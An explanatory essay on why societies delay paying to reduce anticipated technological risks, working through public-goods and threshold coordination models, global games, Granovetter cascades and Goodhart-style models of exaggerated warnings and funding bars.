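# Why Societies Wait for Extreme Warnings Before Paying to Reduce Technological Risks

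## The claim and the terms it uses

Societies often learn that a technology could do serious harm years before it does any, and often do little about it in the meantime. DNA synthesis is a current example. Customers send a company a list of DNA bases online, and the company makes the molecule and posts it back. Someone could use the same service to rebuild a dangerous virus. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) describes how companies had responded to this risk by the end of 2024. Those that do roughly 80% of DNA synthesis belonged to a consortium whose members check orders against a database of known pathogens. Few laws govern the field, and this standard is weak. The companies run the checks themselves and voluntarily, and Nielsen thinks a bad actor could easily evade them.

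Explanations of this kind of delay tend to run three claims together:

1. Societies leave an anticipated technological danger alone until the warning about it is extreme.
2. Particular mechanisms explain the wait, chiefly the difficulty of getting people to pay for protection that everyone shares, the distortion of warnings by those who depend on them, and the rewards that voters give politicians.
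3. Societies also spend too little on finding and checking dangers, for related reasons.

Any of these could hold without the others. Societies might wait for extreme warnings because most moderate ones turn out to be wrong, in which case the delay is real but not a mistake. Or a government might respond promptly to every warning it receives and still pay nobody to look for unnoticed dangers. The funding bar is the level a warning must reach before a society pays to act on it. The dispute is over how high the bar is, why, and whether it should be lower.

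Finding and checking dangers ("search and assessment") is different work from making them less likely or less harmful ("risk-reduction work"). *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives two examples from nuclear weapons. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. The atmospheric calculation didn't make any bomb safer, but it showed that people could stop worrying about one danger. Search can also be hazardous, which complicates the claim that governments fund too little of it. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who objects to researchers looking for animal viruses that could start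 pandemics and then publishing them, ranked by threat.

### Extreme in what way?

A warning is a public claim, made before the harm occurs, that a danger may come. It can describe the danger as very severe, very likely or very near. Some warnings are also more visible to the public than others, whatever their content.

A danger's severity, probability and nearness diverge more often than the phrase "extreme warning" suggests. A one in a thousand chance of a million deaths and a one in ten chance of ten thousand deaths both amount to a thousand expected deaths, but there is no reason to think that voters or ministers treat them alike. The bar for funding also means something different on each scale. Waiting until a danger is probable may be sensible, at least if protection is costly and quick to arrange, but a government that waits until a danger is near will be late for anything that takes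 decades to fix, even if it was certain of the danger all along.

American product labels show how much the immediacy of a harm can matter. *Efficient Warnings* recounts that Congress began in 1927 by requiring sellers to put a "poison" label on a dozen of the most toxic chemicals, such as sulfuric acid. The first food and drug warnings, a decade later, also focused on imminent hazards. In 1966, the rules first covered products that posed no risk of immediate harm.

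Visibility concerns what people know about each other. If everyone has seen a warning and knows that everyone else has seen it, acting on it carries less risk of looking foolish or acting alone. The debate over whether AI will ever set off a "fire alarm" is mostly about this shared knowledge.

A warning shot, unlike a warning, is a real but limited harm, or a near miss, that people take as a sign of a larger harm. Castle Bravo's fallout gave more than a thousand people serious radiation exposure, and it was a warning shot for anyone who took it as a sign of what a nuclear war would do. A society that ignores every warning and then responds to the first warning shot has been waiting for harm, and more alarming language would not have made it act sooner. Nielsen expects something like this with AI. He argues that if AI causes major disasters in the next decade or two, "that will radically change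 what is realistic", so people should develop imaginative proposals now so that they are ready.

### Public goods, free riding and Goodhart's law

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement even for a neighbour who refused to contribute. Free riding means leaving others to provide such a good, as when everyone in an office wants a clean kitchen sink but hopes somebody else will scrub it.

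Protection from a shared danger is often a public good, and whether anyone provides it might depend on the size of the danger. Suppose a flood wall costs 100 and would spare each of 50 households a loss of 10. The wall is worth 500 to the households together, but none gains enough to build it alone. Now suppose a warning convinces each household that it stands to lose 150. Any one of them would build the whole wall if nobody else did, though each would still prefer that a neighbour paid. This is the simplest reason to expect moderate warnings to fail where extreme ones succeed, and it doesn't require anyone to be stupid or act in bad faith.

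Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) gives the example of a call centre that judges its agents on average call length. The agents start rushing, and short calls no longer indicate good service. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call the general problem "proxy failure" and regard it as an inherent risk in any system that pursues goals.

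### Nielsen's safety loop

Societies can become safer despite free riding, and Nielsen's 2024 essay is largely about how they do so. He uses the term "safety loop" for the process in which people notice or anticipate a harm and change the product or the rules in response.

This loop works well in markets when the harm is quick and buyers can see it. Nielsen's example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. After several fatal crashes its sales never recovered, and other manufacturers studied the failures and built safer aircraft. (In 2026 Nielsen repeated the popular story that square windows caused the crashes, then published a correction, which doesn't affect his point about incentives.) Often the prospect of such losses is enough to make a product fairly safe by the time its first version goes on sale.

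The loop works poorly when harm takes decades to appear, is hard to measure, falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller, or spreads thinly over everyone. Nielsen's examples include asbestos, leaded petrol and carbon dioxide. He uses the term "non-market parts of safety" for protection that companies have no short-term commercial interest in supplying. Seat-belt laws are a simple example, since many car makers opposed them for a long time. In such cases, governments, campaigners and treaties have to close the loop. Nielsen thinks they have done so impressively often. He sees a common principle behind the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the Clean Air Act and the agreements that phased out CFCs, which is that "the worse the anticipated threat", the better humanity is able to respond.

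Nielsen uses "anticipated" to refer to a shared belief about the danger, which people have to build through research and argument, rather than the danger's true size. On this account, a grave danger that few people believe in gets a weak response.

Nielsen's claim is similar to the claim that societies wait for extreme warnings before acting, but it is weaker. He says that graver expectations bring better responses, but he doesn't propose a threshold below which societies do nothing. He also draws this pattern from a list of successes, without listing grave warnings that failed to bring an adequate response. His essay does include two partial failures, since he judges the response to nuclear war and climate change insufficient so far, despite many frightening predictions about both.

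He explains well why the necessary belief can be so hard to build for the very worst dangers. Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed scenario, but the people able to write one hesitate to publish it in case it helps somebody carry it out. An argument strong enough to convince everyone would probably lead them to avert the disaster, so the disaster could never serve as proof. The bar for such dangers may be high partly because nobody wants to produce the evidence that would meet it.

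### The Goodhart argument about warnings

Suppose a legislature cannot judge technological dangers for itself and decides what to fund by how alarming the warnings sound. Researchers and campaigners notice which warnings bring in money, and some of them make their next warning more alarming. How alarming a warning sounds then depends on the need for funds as well as the size of the danger. Legislators learn to discount all warnings, including a scientist's moderate and accurate one, so it takes a more alarming warning to get funding even though no danger has grown.

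A short search found no author who makes this argument in full. It combines several separate results, and the researchers behind each one claim much less than the whole argument.

Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, come closest. In their model, a number of identical people, or countries, each gain from an activity such as burning fuel, and each suffer from the total damage. An expert knows how bad the damage will be and wants to maximise the welfare of the whole group, but can only send a message that nobody can verify. Each person considers only the damage to himself, while the expert considers the damage to everyone, so in a group of a hundred she gives it a hundred times the weight. Her listeners foresee that she would always have a reason to exaggerate, so they ignore her. Colo and Pommey find that communication tends to fail when there are many contributors, when each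 one's own marginal damage is small and when there is limited uncertainty about the damage, and they think climate change meets all three conditions. They think real experts tell the truth and "speak into the wind".

In this model, free riding can undermine the warning as well as the response to it. But an extreme warning fares no better than a moderate one, because when communication fails, listeners ignore every claim the expert makes. The model therefore explains why audiences ignore warnings, but not why societies wait for extreme ones before paying to reduce a risk.

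Hong and Zhao (2014), in *Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements*, reach a different result with a model of treaty-making. They find that exaggerated accounts of climate damage can, after the fact, bring more countries into an agreement and raise global welfare, though the effect on both is ambiguous when judged in advance. Hong and Zhao offer this possible benefit as a reason why news media and some environmental groups seem to exaggerate.

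The closest testimony about money concerns promises rather than warnings. Participants in *Hype in Science Communication* (2023), a study of quantum physicists, worried that hype directs funding to the small part of a field that does the hyping, and that funders may withdraw when results fall short. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a sceptical letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, asserts that there are "incentives for doomsaying". This is an accusation about motives, and a particular warning may still be true even if the person giving it has an incentive to exaggerate.

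There are incentives to keep quiet as well. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, ran ten studies with 5,342 participants and found people reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expected that if the harm failed to arrive, others would think them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. This cuts against the picture of ever-louder alarm, though the two could coexist if cautious people stay silent and the public hears mainly from the rest. (Caviola and colleagues do not go that far.)

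The same fear may also reduce efforts to find and assess risks. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) points out that serious catastrophic risks from new technology are likely to be novel and rare, with little data available, so scientists who look for them must speculate. These scientists risk disapproval both for being doomsayers and for holding unconventional views. Price draws a comparison with cold fusion and worries that a scientific culture hostile to odd ideas will wrongly dismiss a true warning.

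### The case for waiting

None of this establishes that societies wait too long. Nielsen, who takes the danger from AI very seriously, says that "just-in-time safety" has been wildly successful through history. He grew up expecting the ozone hole, acid rain or nuclear war to kill vast numbers of people, and later noticed that many of the predictions that had worried him had not come true. The economist Robin Hanson has made a more formal case for waiting, based on cost. A low bar for warnings also strains people's attention. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, warns in *Don't look here* that too many risk warnings cause "warning fatigue", in which consumers can no longer pick out the riskiest options.

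By contrast, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the bar for taking a warning of catastrophe seriously should be low, because wrongly dismissing one does much more harm than wrongly heeding it. The two positions are partly compatible, since someone could take a warning seriously enough to pay for checking it and still hold off on expensive precautions. They differ on whether there will be enough time to act once the danger is clear, which varies from one technology to another.

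A separate objection is that societies do act on moderate warnings, in ways too routine to attract notice. Nielsen cites an estimate that, as of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including materials, building codes and detection. No one had to issue extreme warnings to secure that money. However, fire is an old danger that burns down buildings every day, so the figure is better evidence of how societies respond to familiar harms than of how they respond to anticipated ones.

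### What the evidence can show

Models like Colo and Pommey's prove that a mechanism is possible under stated assumptions. They leave open whether it operates anywhere, or how strongly.

Laboratory experiments can test causes directly because the researcher can change the size or certainty of a shared loss and keep everything else the same. But the volunteers play for small sums under rules they have just read, which is quite different from a parliament debating a budget. Experiments that compare alarming and mild messages can also test causes directly, and can reach far more people, but they usually measure opinions or intentions shortly after people read the message.

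Election and budget records show real votes and spending, but most of them cover responses to disasters that have already happened. They therefore provide more evidence about warning shots and ordinary harm than about warnings. A bad flood also changes many things besides what people believe about the next one.

Case histories can establish who gave a warning, when, and what followed, but they are a biased sample because historians write about warnings that came true. To judge whether moderate warnings deserve more money, we also need the false ones, and hardly anyone keeps a list of those. The record on AI avoids some of this hindsight because people are still giving the warnings and the outcome is unknown, but that also means we can't yet tell from it whether the response has been too small.

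## Coordination models of a shared danger

Economists consider a public good worth buying if its total value to everyone who benefits exceeds its cost. Paul Samuelson set out the theory behind this rule in 1954, in a paper only two and a half pages long (Pickhardt, 2009, *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*).

As with the flood wall, the people who have to pay don't make this calculation. Suppose ten states can each spend 4 to make a shared danger less likely, and each payment is worth 1 to each of the ten. All ten should pay, but each does better to keep its money whatever the others do, so none pays and each ends up 6 worse off than if all had paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

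Olson (1965) built a theory of organised groups on this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Econlib explains that he thought collective action could succeed, but only if organisers gave individuals a reason to help pay.

A more serious warning raises the value of each payment. By Samuelson's rule, the ten states should start paying once a payment is worth 0.4 to each of them, but a state acting for itself has no reason to pay until a payment is worth 4 to it. Free riding alone therefore makes the value needed to prompt payment ten times too high here. The more interesting models concern dangers where effort has no effect until it reaches a threshold.

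### A disaster that four payments would avert

The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of space debris. Beyond some critical amount of debris in low orbit, each collision makes further collisions much more likely, and the cascade could leave that orbit unusable. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) showed that a danger threshold like this can turn a free-riding problem into a coordination problem, in which each party is willing to do its share if enough others do theirs.

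In a simple example, ten states each choose whether to pay 4 or nothing. If at least four pay, there is no disaster. Otherwise, each of the ten loses L with probability p. The states decide once, at the same time, and each cares only about its own average outcome, so a warning affects their decisions only through the expected loss, pL.

Four payments cost 16 and spare each of the ten states an expected loss of pL, or 10pL in total, so paying is worthwhile for the group when pL exceeds 1.6. A state that expects exactly three others to pay can prevent the disaster by spending 4. This spares it an expected loss of pL, so paying is worthwhile for that state only when pL exceeds 4. If L is 100, the group should act on a warning that puts the chance of disaster above 1.6%, but no state will make the decisive fourth payment until the chance exceeds 4%.

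The bars differ because the group counts ten states' losses and a single state counts only its own. This made the gap tenfold in the ordinary public-goods problem, but here it is only 2.5-fold (4 divided by 1.6). Each of the four payers can correctly credit its own payment with averting the whole loss, because the other three payments would achieve nothing without it. The same benefit therefore gives four states a reason to pay, which divides the gap by four.

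Even this gap exists only because payments must be made in units of 4. If the states could split the 16 evenly, each would pay 1.6, every share would be decisive, and the two bars would be the same.

### When nobody knows how many payments it takes

For most technological dangers, nobody knows how much effort is enough. Suppose the number of states that must pay to avert a disaster, k, is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. If six states pay, they avert the disaster when k is 6 or less, which has a probability of 6 in 10. A seventh payment raises that to 7 in 10, and each of the other payments also adds 1 in 10.

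One more payment costs 4 and saves each of the ten states a tenth of pL, for a total of pL. The payment is therefore worthwhile for the group once pL reaches 4, but the state that pays gets only a tenth of the benefit, so for that state pL must reach 40. If L is 100, the group should act on a 4% chance of disaster, while a single state waits for 40%. If L is only 30, no warning about probability will persuade a single state to pay, because even certain disaster raises pL only to 30.

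Even a little uncertainty about k has some of this effect. Suppose k is 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. Five payments guarantee safety and cost 20, so the group's bar is 2. But each of the five payers now has only a one in three chance of being decisive, so its bar is 12.

| Payments needed to avert the disaster | Group's bar (pL) | Single state's bar (pL) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 3, 4 or 5, equally likely | 2 | 12 |
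| Any number from 1 to 10, equally likely | 4 | 40 |

The clearest reason the coordination models give for a society waiting until a warning is extreme is uncertainty about how much joint effort is enough. In the example, this uncertainty makes each state doubt that its own contribution will matter, even though nobody is short-sighted or doubts the warning.

### Treaties and a known threshold

Barrett's own model, which is about climate change, adds a benefit from cutting emissions that doesn't depend on reaching the threshold. Each unit a country cuts slows gradual warming, which helps every country a little. If total cuts fall short of the threshold, each country also loses X to a catastrophe. In one of his examples there are 20 countries, each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The threshold is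 600 units in total, or 30 per country.

If the countries meet the threshold, each gets a benefit of 600 at a cost of 450, a net gain of 150. If they cooperate on gradual warming but ignore the catastrophe, their best option is to cut 20 each, which gives each a benefit of 400 at a cost of 200, a net gain of 200. Leaving aside the catastrophe, each country therefore gains 50 less by meeting the threshold, so meeting it is worthwhile if the catastrophe would cost each more than 50.

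A single country, however, may gain by defecting. If the other 19 cut 30 units each, it could cut only 1, the amount it would cut for its own sake. It would save 449.5 in costs and lose 29 in benefits, a net gain of 420.5 if its defection doesn't trigger the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost each country more than 420.5, none gains by triggering it, and, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the loss is between 50 and 420.5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and he finds that in this example a treaty fails completely to avert the catastrophe.

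A treaty can make quitting worse than staying. Suppose each country would lose 800 in the catastrophe and one country withdraws. The other 19 can reduce their total cuts from 570 to 559, leaving the quitter to cut the remaining 41 units needed to avoid the catastrophe. The quitter is just better off doing so than facing the catastrophe, so it cuts 41 units instead of the 30 it would have cut as a member. Barrett calls this the opposite of free riding.

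He then separates two kinds of uncertainty that warnings usually mix together. If countries know where the threshold lies but are unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, they replace X with the expected damage and coordinate as before, provided they care only about averages. He mentions the Millennium Bug, which had a known date but unknown damage. If countries are unsure where the threshold lies, coordination usually collapses, because a small shortfall makes catastrophe only slightly more likely instead of certain, so the penalty for free riding is also slight.

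Barrett illustrates this with a threshold that could lie anywhere between 590 and 610. The group's bar rises only from 50 to 55, but he puts the bar for coordination at 8,703, about 158 times as high. The 8,703 figure looks like a mistake. To be safe, each country must now cut 30.5 units. A country that cuts one unit less saves about 29.5 on balance and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20. It therefore has no reason to cheat once X/20 exceeds 29.5, which puts the bar at 590. A bar of 590 makes sense because the 20-unit range is narrower than one country's contribution, so a country that withdraws still brings on the catastrophe.

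His conclusion does hold when the uncertainty is wide. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 450 and 750, the same calculation gives a bar of 10,950 for a single country (his figure is 13,323) and 153 for the group. Uncertainty about the threshold is very damaging when it is large compared with what any one country can do.

More frightening estimates of the damage may therefore achieve less than better estimates of how much effort would be enough. The far extreme is an exception. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that under certain assumptions the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite, and Barrett observes that each country would then want to do everything it could on its own, so no coordination would be needed.

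### Why the warning must also be public

So far each state has known what the others would do. In the earlier case where all ten states know that four payments are enough, if no state expects any other to pay, none will pay, because a state that paid alone would spend 4 without reducing the risk. "Nobody pays" is then an equilibrium, meaning that no state can gain by changing only its own decision. It remains one however large pL becomes, even if every state fully believes a warning of total ruin.

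Common knowledge could move the states to act. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten foreign ministers who each read the same secret report all know about the danger, but each may wonder whether the others have read it, or whether they think he has. If they hear the report together, those doubts disappear.

The ministers still have to settle who pays. If they leave without a plan, each state might decide more or less at random. The chance that exactly three of the other nine pay is then at most about 27.3%, reached only if each pays with a probability of one in three. A state's bar is therefore at least 4 divided by 0.273, or about 14.6. A treaty that names four payers brings it back to 4. Shared alarm without a plan is a poor substitute for a treaty, though a sufficiently extreme warning can partly offset doubt about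 what others will do.

When k could be anything from 1 to 10, common knowledge matters much less. If pL is above 40, a state gains by paying regardless of what the others do, so even a private warning would be enough to make it pay.

### Thresholds for joining in

Real states and voters also watch what others do before committing themselves, and they differ in how much company they need. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model on these differences. In Granovetter (1978), *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, a person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before he will. ("Joining threshold" is a safer name for it here, to keep it apart from the danger threshold.)

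His best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a joining threshold of 0, one of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

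The same arithmetic applies to paying for protection. Take the second crowd, where one person acts and 99 watch, and suppose that a slightly graver warning lowers everybody's joining threshold by one. That closes the gap at 1, and all 100 people act. Nearly all of them had already been ready to act if slightly more people had joined, but an observer who saw the society ignore every milder warning and then respond completely might conclude that its members had been complacent. Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what the group does, and this applies to inaction as much as to riots.

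Jumps like this can also happen in less neatly arranged crowds. Granovetter also tried joining thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the number of people who ended up acting rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact mix of people, and so more predictable. A few people who act on a whim can fill the gaps that would otherwise stop a cascade. Societies may therefore stall less often than the two crowds suggest.

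### Public signals in global games

People in Granovetter's model can see who has already acted, but governments often have to commit before they can see what others have done, so they must guess how others have read the evidence. Economists study such guesses with "global games", in which each player gets its own slightly inaccurate information about the situation.

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin 2000) begins with Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme's investment example, which works equally well for a joint defence. Two states each decide whether to join. If both join, each gets v, the value of a successful defence after costs, which is higher when the danger is graver. A state that joins alone gets v minus 1, and a state that stays out gets 0. When both know v exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one where both join and one where neither does.

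Now let each state have only its own report of v, with a small error:

1. A state whose report is below 0 stays out, since it expects to lose by joining even if the other state joins too.
2. A state whose report is just above 0 knows that the other's report is about as likely to be lower as higher. There is roughly an even chance that the other stays out, which would cost it 1, and it has almost nothing to gain. It stays out as well.
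3. Both states can work this out, so a state with a slightly higher report has the same worry and stays out too.
4. The argument stops at a report of one half, where a gain of 0.5 just balances an even chance of losing 1.

The states join only if their reports exceed 0.5, however small the errors in those reports are. Both would gain from a joint defence at any value above 0, but they leave dangers between 0 and 0.5 unaddressed even when both have good evidence of them, because each worries about how the other will interpret its own evidence.

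If both states also see a public report as accurate as their private ones, with typical errors of 1 in each, a state combines the two reports it has into one estimate of v. By Morris and Shin's formula, a state joins when its estimate exceeds 0.3 if the public report was 0.94, but only when it exceeds 0.7 if the public report was 0.06. A state that estimates v at 0.5 therefore joins in the first case and stays out in the second, because the public report changes what it expects the other state to do. In the middle of the range, the public report counts for about twice as much as its accuracy alone would justify.

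Public statements can therefore raise as well as lower the threshold of private evidence at which states act. A reassuring announcement gives every state, even one with alarming evidence of its own, a reason to expect the others not to act. If the public report is much more accurate than the private ones, the two equilibria return, and even an alarming public report may leave the states waiting for each other.

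Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's work on television advertising as evidence that publicity matters in practice. Chwe noticed that advertisers pay more per viewer during the Super Bowl, the American football final, than for smaller audiences. These advertisers tend to sell things that people prefer to buy if others do, such as beer or (at the time) an Apple Macintosh, rather than batteries. People who see an advertisement during the Super Bowl know that everyone else is watching. This evidence is indirect and concerns shopping rather than danger.

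*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) describes a drawback of public signals. In its model, people want to be right but also want to match each other. If they care equally about both, and public and private information are equally accurate, they give the public signal two thirds of the weight instead of half. Any error in the public signal then does more damage, even though everyone behaves rationally. For the same reason, a false public alarm would do more harm than a false private one. However, matching others has no value to society as a whole in this model, while a joint defence depends on it, so the case against publicity is weaker there.

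The global-games results don't apply exactly to the ten states either. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* explains that economists extended the two-player result to many players for cases where each player's action makes the others more eager to act. Among the ten states, this is true only up to the fourth payment, because a fifth payment is wasted.

### What can lower the bar

All the thresholds so far come from models in which states meet once, have no leader and pay only for themselves. Changing any of these conditions can make a moderate warning enough.

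In theory, repeated dealings have the largest effect. Suppose the danger returns every year with k again unknown, and the states agree that if anyone fails to pay, nobody will ever pay again. A state that cheats saves 4 this year but loses a tenth of pL. From next year on, it loses pL minus 4 every year. If it values each year at 90% of the one before, those future losses total nine times the annual loss, and it has no reason to cheat once pL exceeds about 4.4. That is slightly above the group's own bar of 4 and far below the bar of 40 for a single meeting.

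But the threat is hard to believe. Once one state has cheated, the other nine could punish it only by giving up their own protection, so all ten would prefer to forget the matter and start again. Barrett argues that enforcement remains weak even in repeated games if countries can renegotiate in this way. The problem is worse if nobody would survive the disaster, because nobody would be left to punish the cheating.

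Penalties unrelated to the danger avoid the first of these problems. Trade restrictions, for example, helped the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer by turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. But Barrett (2008) cautions in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases instead.

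A large state can lead by paying for others. Suppose one of the ten would lose six times as much as each of the rest and can afford several payments. If k is known to be 4, it will make all four payments itself, at a cost of 16, once 6pL exceeds 16. The threshold for the other states' losses, pL, then falls from 4 to about 2.7, and no treaty or public warning is needed. If k is unknown, the threshold falls from 40 to about 6.7. The small states then pay nothing. The large state may resent this, but it has no reason to leave everyone unprotected to prevent it.

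Side payments let states share the cost of payments that none of them would make alone. If k = 4 and pL = 3, no state will make a payment of 4 by itself, but six states could split the total cost of 16 at about 2.7 each and come out ahead. If one left, the remaining five would owe 3.2 each and would rather risk the disaster, so every member is decisive and has a reason to stay. The four states outside the agreement still do better than the six members because they pay nothing, so all ten may hold out for a long time in the hope of being outsiders.

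A cheaper joint defence lowers every bar in proportion. If a payment costs 1 instead of 4, the single state's bar falls from 4 to 1 when k is known and from 40 to 10 when it isn't. This may partly explain why societies adopt some precautions without much alarm. Cheap private defences can also lead states to act at a lower bar, but they can raise total spending. If each state could shield itself completely for 3, all ten would do so once pL passed 3. They would spend 30 in total, when four joint payments would have given the same protection for 16.

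### Results that depend on identical players

Barrett assumes that all countries are identical. His finding that a successful treaty includes every country depends on this assumption and on each further cut costing more than the last, which makes it cheapest to spread the cuts evenly. In the global game, too, the tipping point is exactly one half only if the two states have the same payoffs. Granovetter's cascades, by contrast, depend on people having different thresholds. If all 100 people in the square had a joining threshold of 1, nobody would start.

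How the losses are divided among the ten states can greatly change a single state's bar for paying, but not the group's, which depends only on the total. Suppose four states would each lose twice the average and the other six a third of it, which leaves the total unchanged. With k known to be 4, the group's bar is still an average expected loss of 1.6, but the four vulnerable states will now pay once the average exceeds 2 rather than 4.

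Inequality helps less when k is unknown. The four vulnerable states start paying earlier, at an average of 20 instead of 40, but their payments give only a four in ten chance of safety. The other six don't pay until the average reaches 120.

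## Goodhart models of warnings and funding

The ten states in the coordination models all believed the warning, though they might disagree about who should pay. Real funders are often less sure. A ministry deciding how much to spend on defending against engineered viruses can't measure the danger itself, so it depends on specialists, some of whom will receive the money. Funders would have to discount warnings even if every warner were honest, whereas in the Goodhart argument the funding bar is high because warners exaggerate and so teach funders to discount every warning.

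### What honest errors do to the bar

Suppose the severity of dangers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so about 2.3% of dangers exceed 2. A specialist studies each danger and reports its true severity plus an honest error, which follows its own bell curve centered on 0. A funder pays for risk-reduction work only if it expects the true severity to be at least 2.

If the errors also have a variance of 1, then on average half of any high report is error. The funder's best estimate is half the reported figure, so a report must reach 4 to get funding. If the errors have a variance of 4, the best estimate is only a fifth of the report, and the report must reach 10. (In general, the funder divides the report by one plus the error variance.)

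Only about 0.23% of reports reach the funding threshold when the error variance is 1, and about 4 in a million do when it is 4. Even in the more accurate case, the funder pays for only about 6% of the dangers whose true severity exceeds 2, and a danger needs a true severity of 4 to have an even chance of funding.

Given what it knows, the funder is right not to pay after a report of 3, because that report implies an expected severity of 1.5, below the level at which it wants to pay. From outside, this looks like a society that ignores all but extreme warnings.

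Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this effect "regressional Goodhart" in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Anyone who selects dangers with high reports also selects reports with large errors, and Manheim and Garrabrant think no choice of measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, still describes it as apparently the easiest Goodhart effect to beat, because Bayes's rule corrects for it. The funder here has already applied that correction, which prevents overpaying but can't show which moderate reports came from severe dangers.

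A funder who skips the correction will run into what Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe. If someone takes a set of unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest, the truth will on average be lower than the estimate, because the highest estimate probably got there with the help of an error. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the original paper, give the size of the effect for three options. If three dangers are equally severe and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the highest estimate overstates the truth by 0.85 on average. If the true severities lie one unit apart, the funder identifies the worst danger 73% of the time, and the estimate it acts on is still 0.54 too high on average. (The original paper had put this at 0.22.)

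More candidates make the problem worse. With 30 equally severe dangers, the highest estimate is about 2 units too high on average.

SciTechDaily gives the example of a San Jose job programme whose workers ended up earning about $6,500 a year more than their peers. The US Department of Labor therefore tried the programme in another 12 cities in the 1990s, but it did not repeat the result.

Smith and Winkler suggest that repeated disappointment of this kind may help make decision makers sceptical of analysis in general. A minister who has funded five alarming reports and found each danger milder than described might conclude that the specialists were lying, even though they could all have been honest.

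### One exaggerator in ten

Manheim and Garrabrant separate errors like these from "adversarial" effects, in which other people react to the measure. Their best-known example, which they note is historically doubtful, is the story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Paying for alarming reports gives people a similar reason to produce more of them.

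Suppose the error variance is 1 and one warner in ten starts adding 3 to every report. This works well at first, because 24% of the exaggerators' reports clear the old bar of 4. The funder then learns that a tenth of warners exaggerate, and by how much, but can't tell which ones.

More than four in five reports of 4 now come from exaggerators, so the expected severity behind such a report falls from 2 to about 0.8. The bar rises to just under 7, almost as high as if everyone added 3, because nearly all reports around 7 come from exaggerators. Even if only one person in a hundred exaggerated, the bar would rise to about 6.9.

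The exaggerators lose little by this, since about 0.24% of their reports still pass. The share of honest reports that pass falls from 0.23% to about 4 in ten million. An honest warner who starts adding 3 to her reports makes each one about six thousand times more likely to pass.

If all the other warners also exaggerate by 3, however, the damage disappears. The funder subtracts 3 from every report, the bar settles at 7, and 0.23% of reports pass, as they did when everyone was honest. Reports with a uniform exaggeration that everyone knows about are as informative as honest ones. The harm comes from differences between warners that funders can't see. If warners added 3 on average, but the amount varied between them with a variance of 3, that variation would act like extra error. The total error variance would be 4, the bar would rise to 13, and only about 4 reports in a million would pass.

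The Goodhart argument therefore needs a qualification: inflation hurts honest warners most when they are hard to tell apart from exaggerators.

Warners can also mislead without saying anything false. An institute that runs 20 honest analyses of the same danger and publishes only the most alarming will, on average, overstate the danger by nearly 1.9 times the typical error of a single analysis. Funders may do similar damage through what Manheim and Garrabrant call "causal" effects. For example, a health ministry that wants the cabinet to take epidemics more seriously could order its agencies to raise every rating by one level, even though the danger had not changed.

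### Why an honest warner might inflate

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) explains how exaggeration can become normal even among people who dislike lying. In the model, a sender knows a number, such as the severity of a danger, and wants the receiver to think it is higher. Lying has a cost, which might be a penalty, the effort of falsifying evidence or a bad conscience, and the cost rises faster as the lie grows. The receiver doesn't know the number, but knows the cost of lying and how strong the sender's incentive to exaggerate is.

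Almost every sender exaggerates, but the receiver expects this and adjusts, so she isn't systematically fooled. If a sender told the plain truth, the receiver would still apply the usual discount and conclude that the danger was milder than it is. Senders therefore accept the downsides of lying just to avoid being misunderstood.

In a simplified version, a warner wants the funder to believe that a danger is 1 unit worse than it is. His loss is the square of the gap between the belief he wants and the funder's actual belief, plus k times the square of his exaggeration. If there is no upper limit on what he can claim, he exaggerates by 1/k in equilibrium. He therefore adds 3 units when k is 1/3, and 6 units if the penalty for lying is halved, making k 1/6.

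Kartik's scale does have a top, so senders with high numbers run out of room to exaggerate and end up making the same few claims. Senders with low numbers each make a different claim, which lets the receiver work out the truth. If the penalty for lying is large, only a narrow band of senders at the top is affected, but if it is small, the band is wide and the language is extremely inflated.

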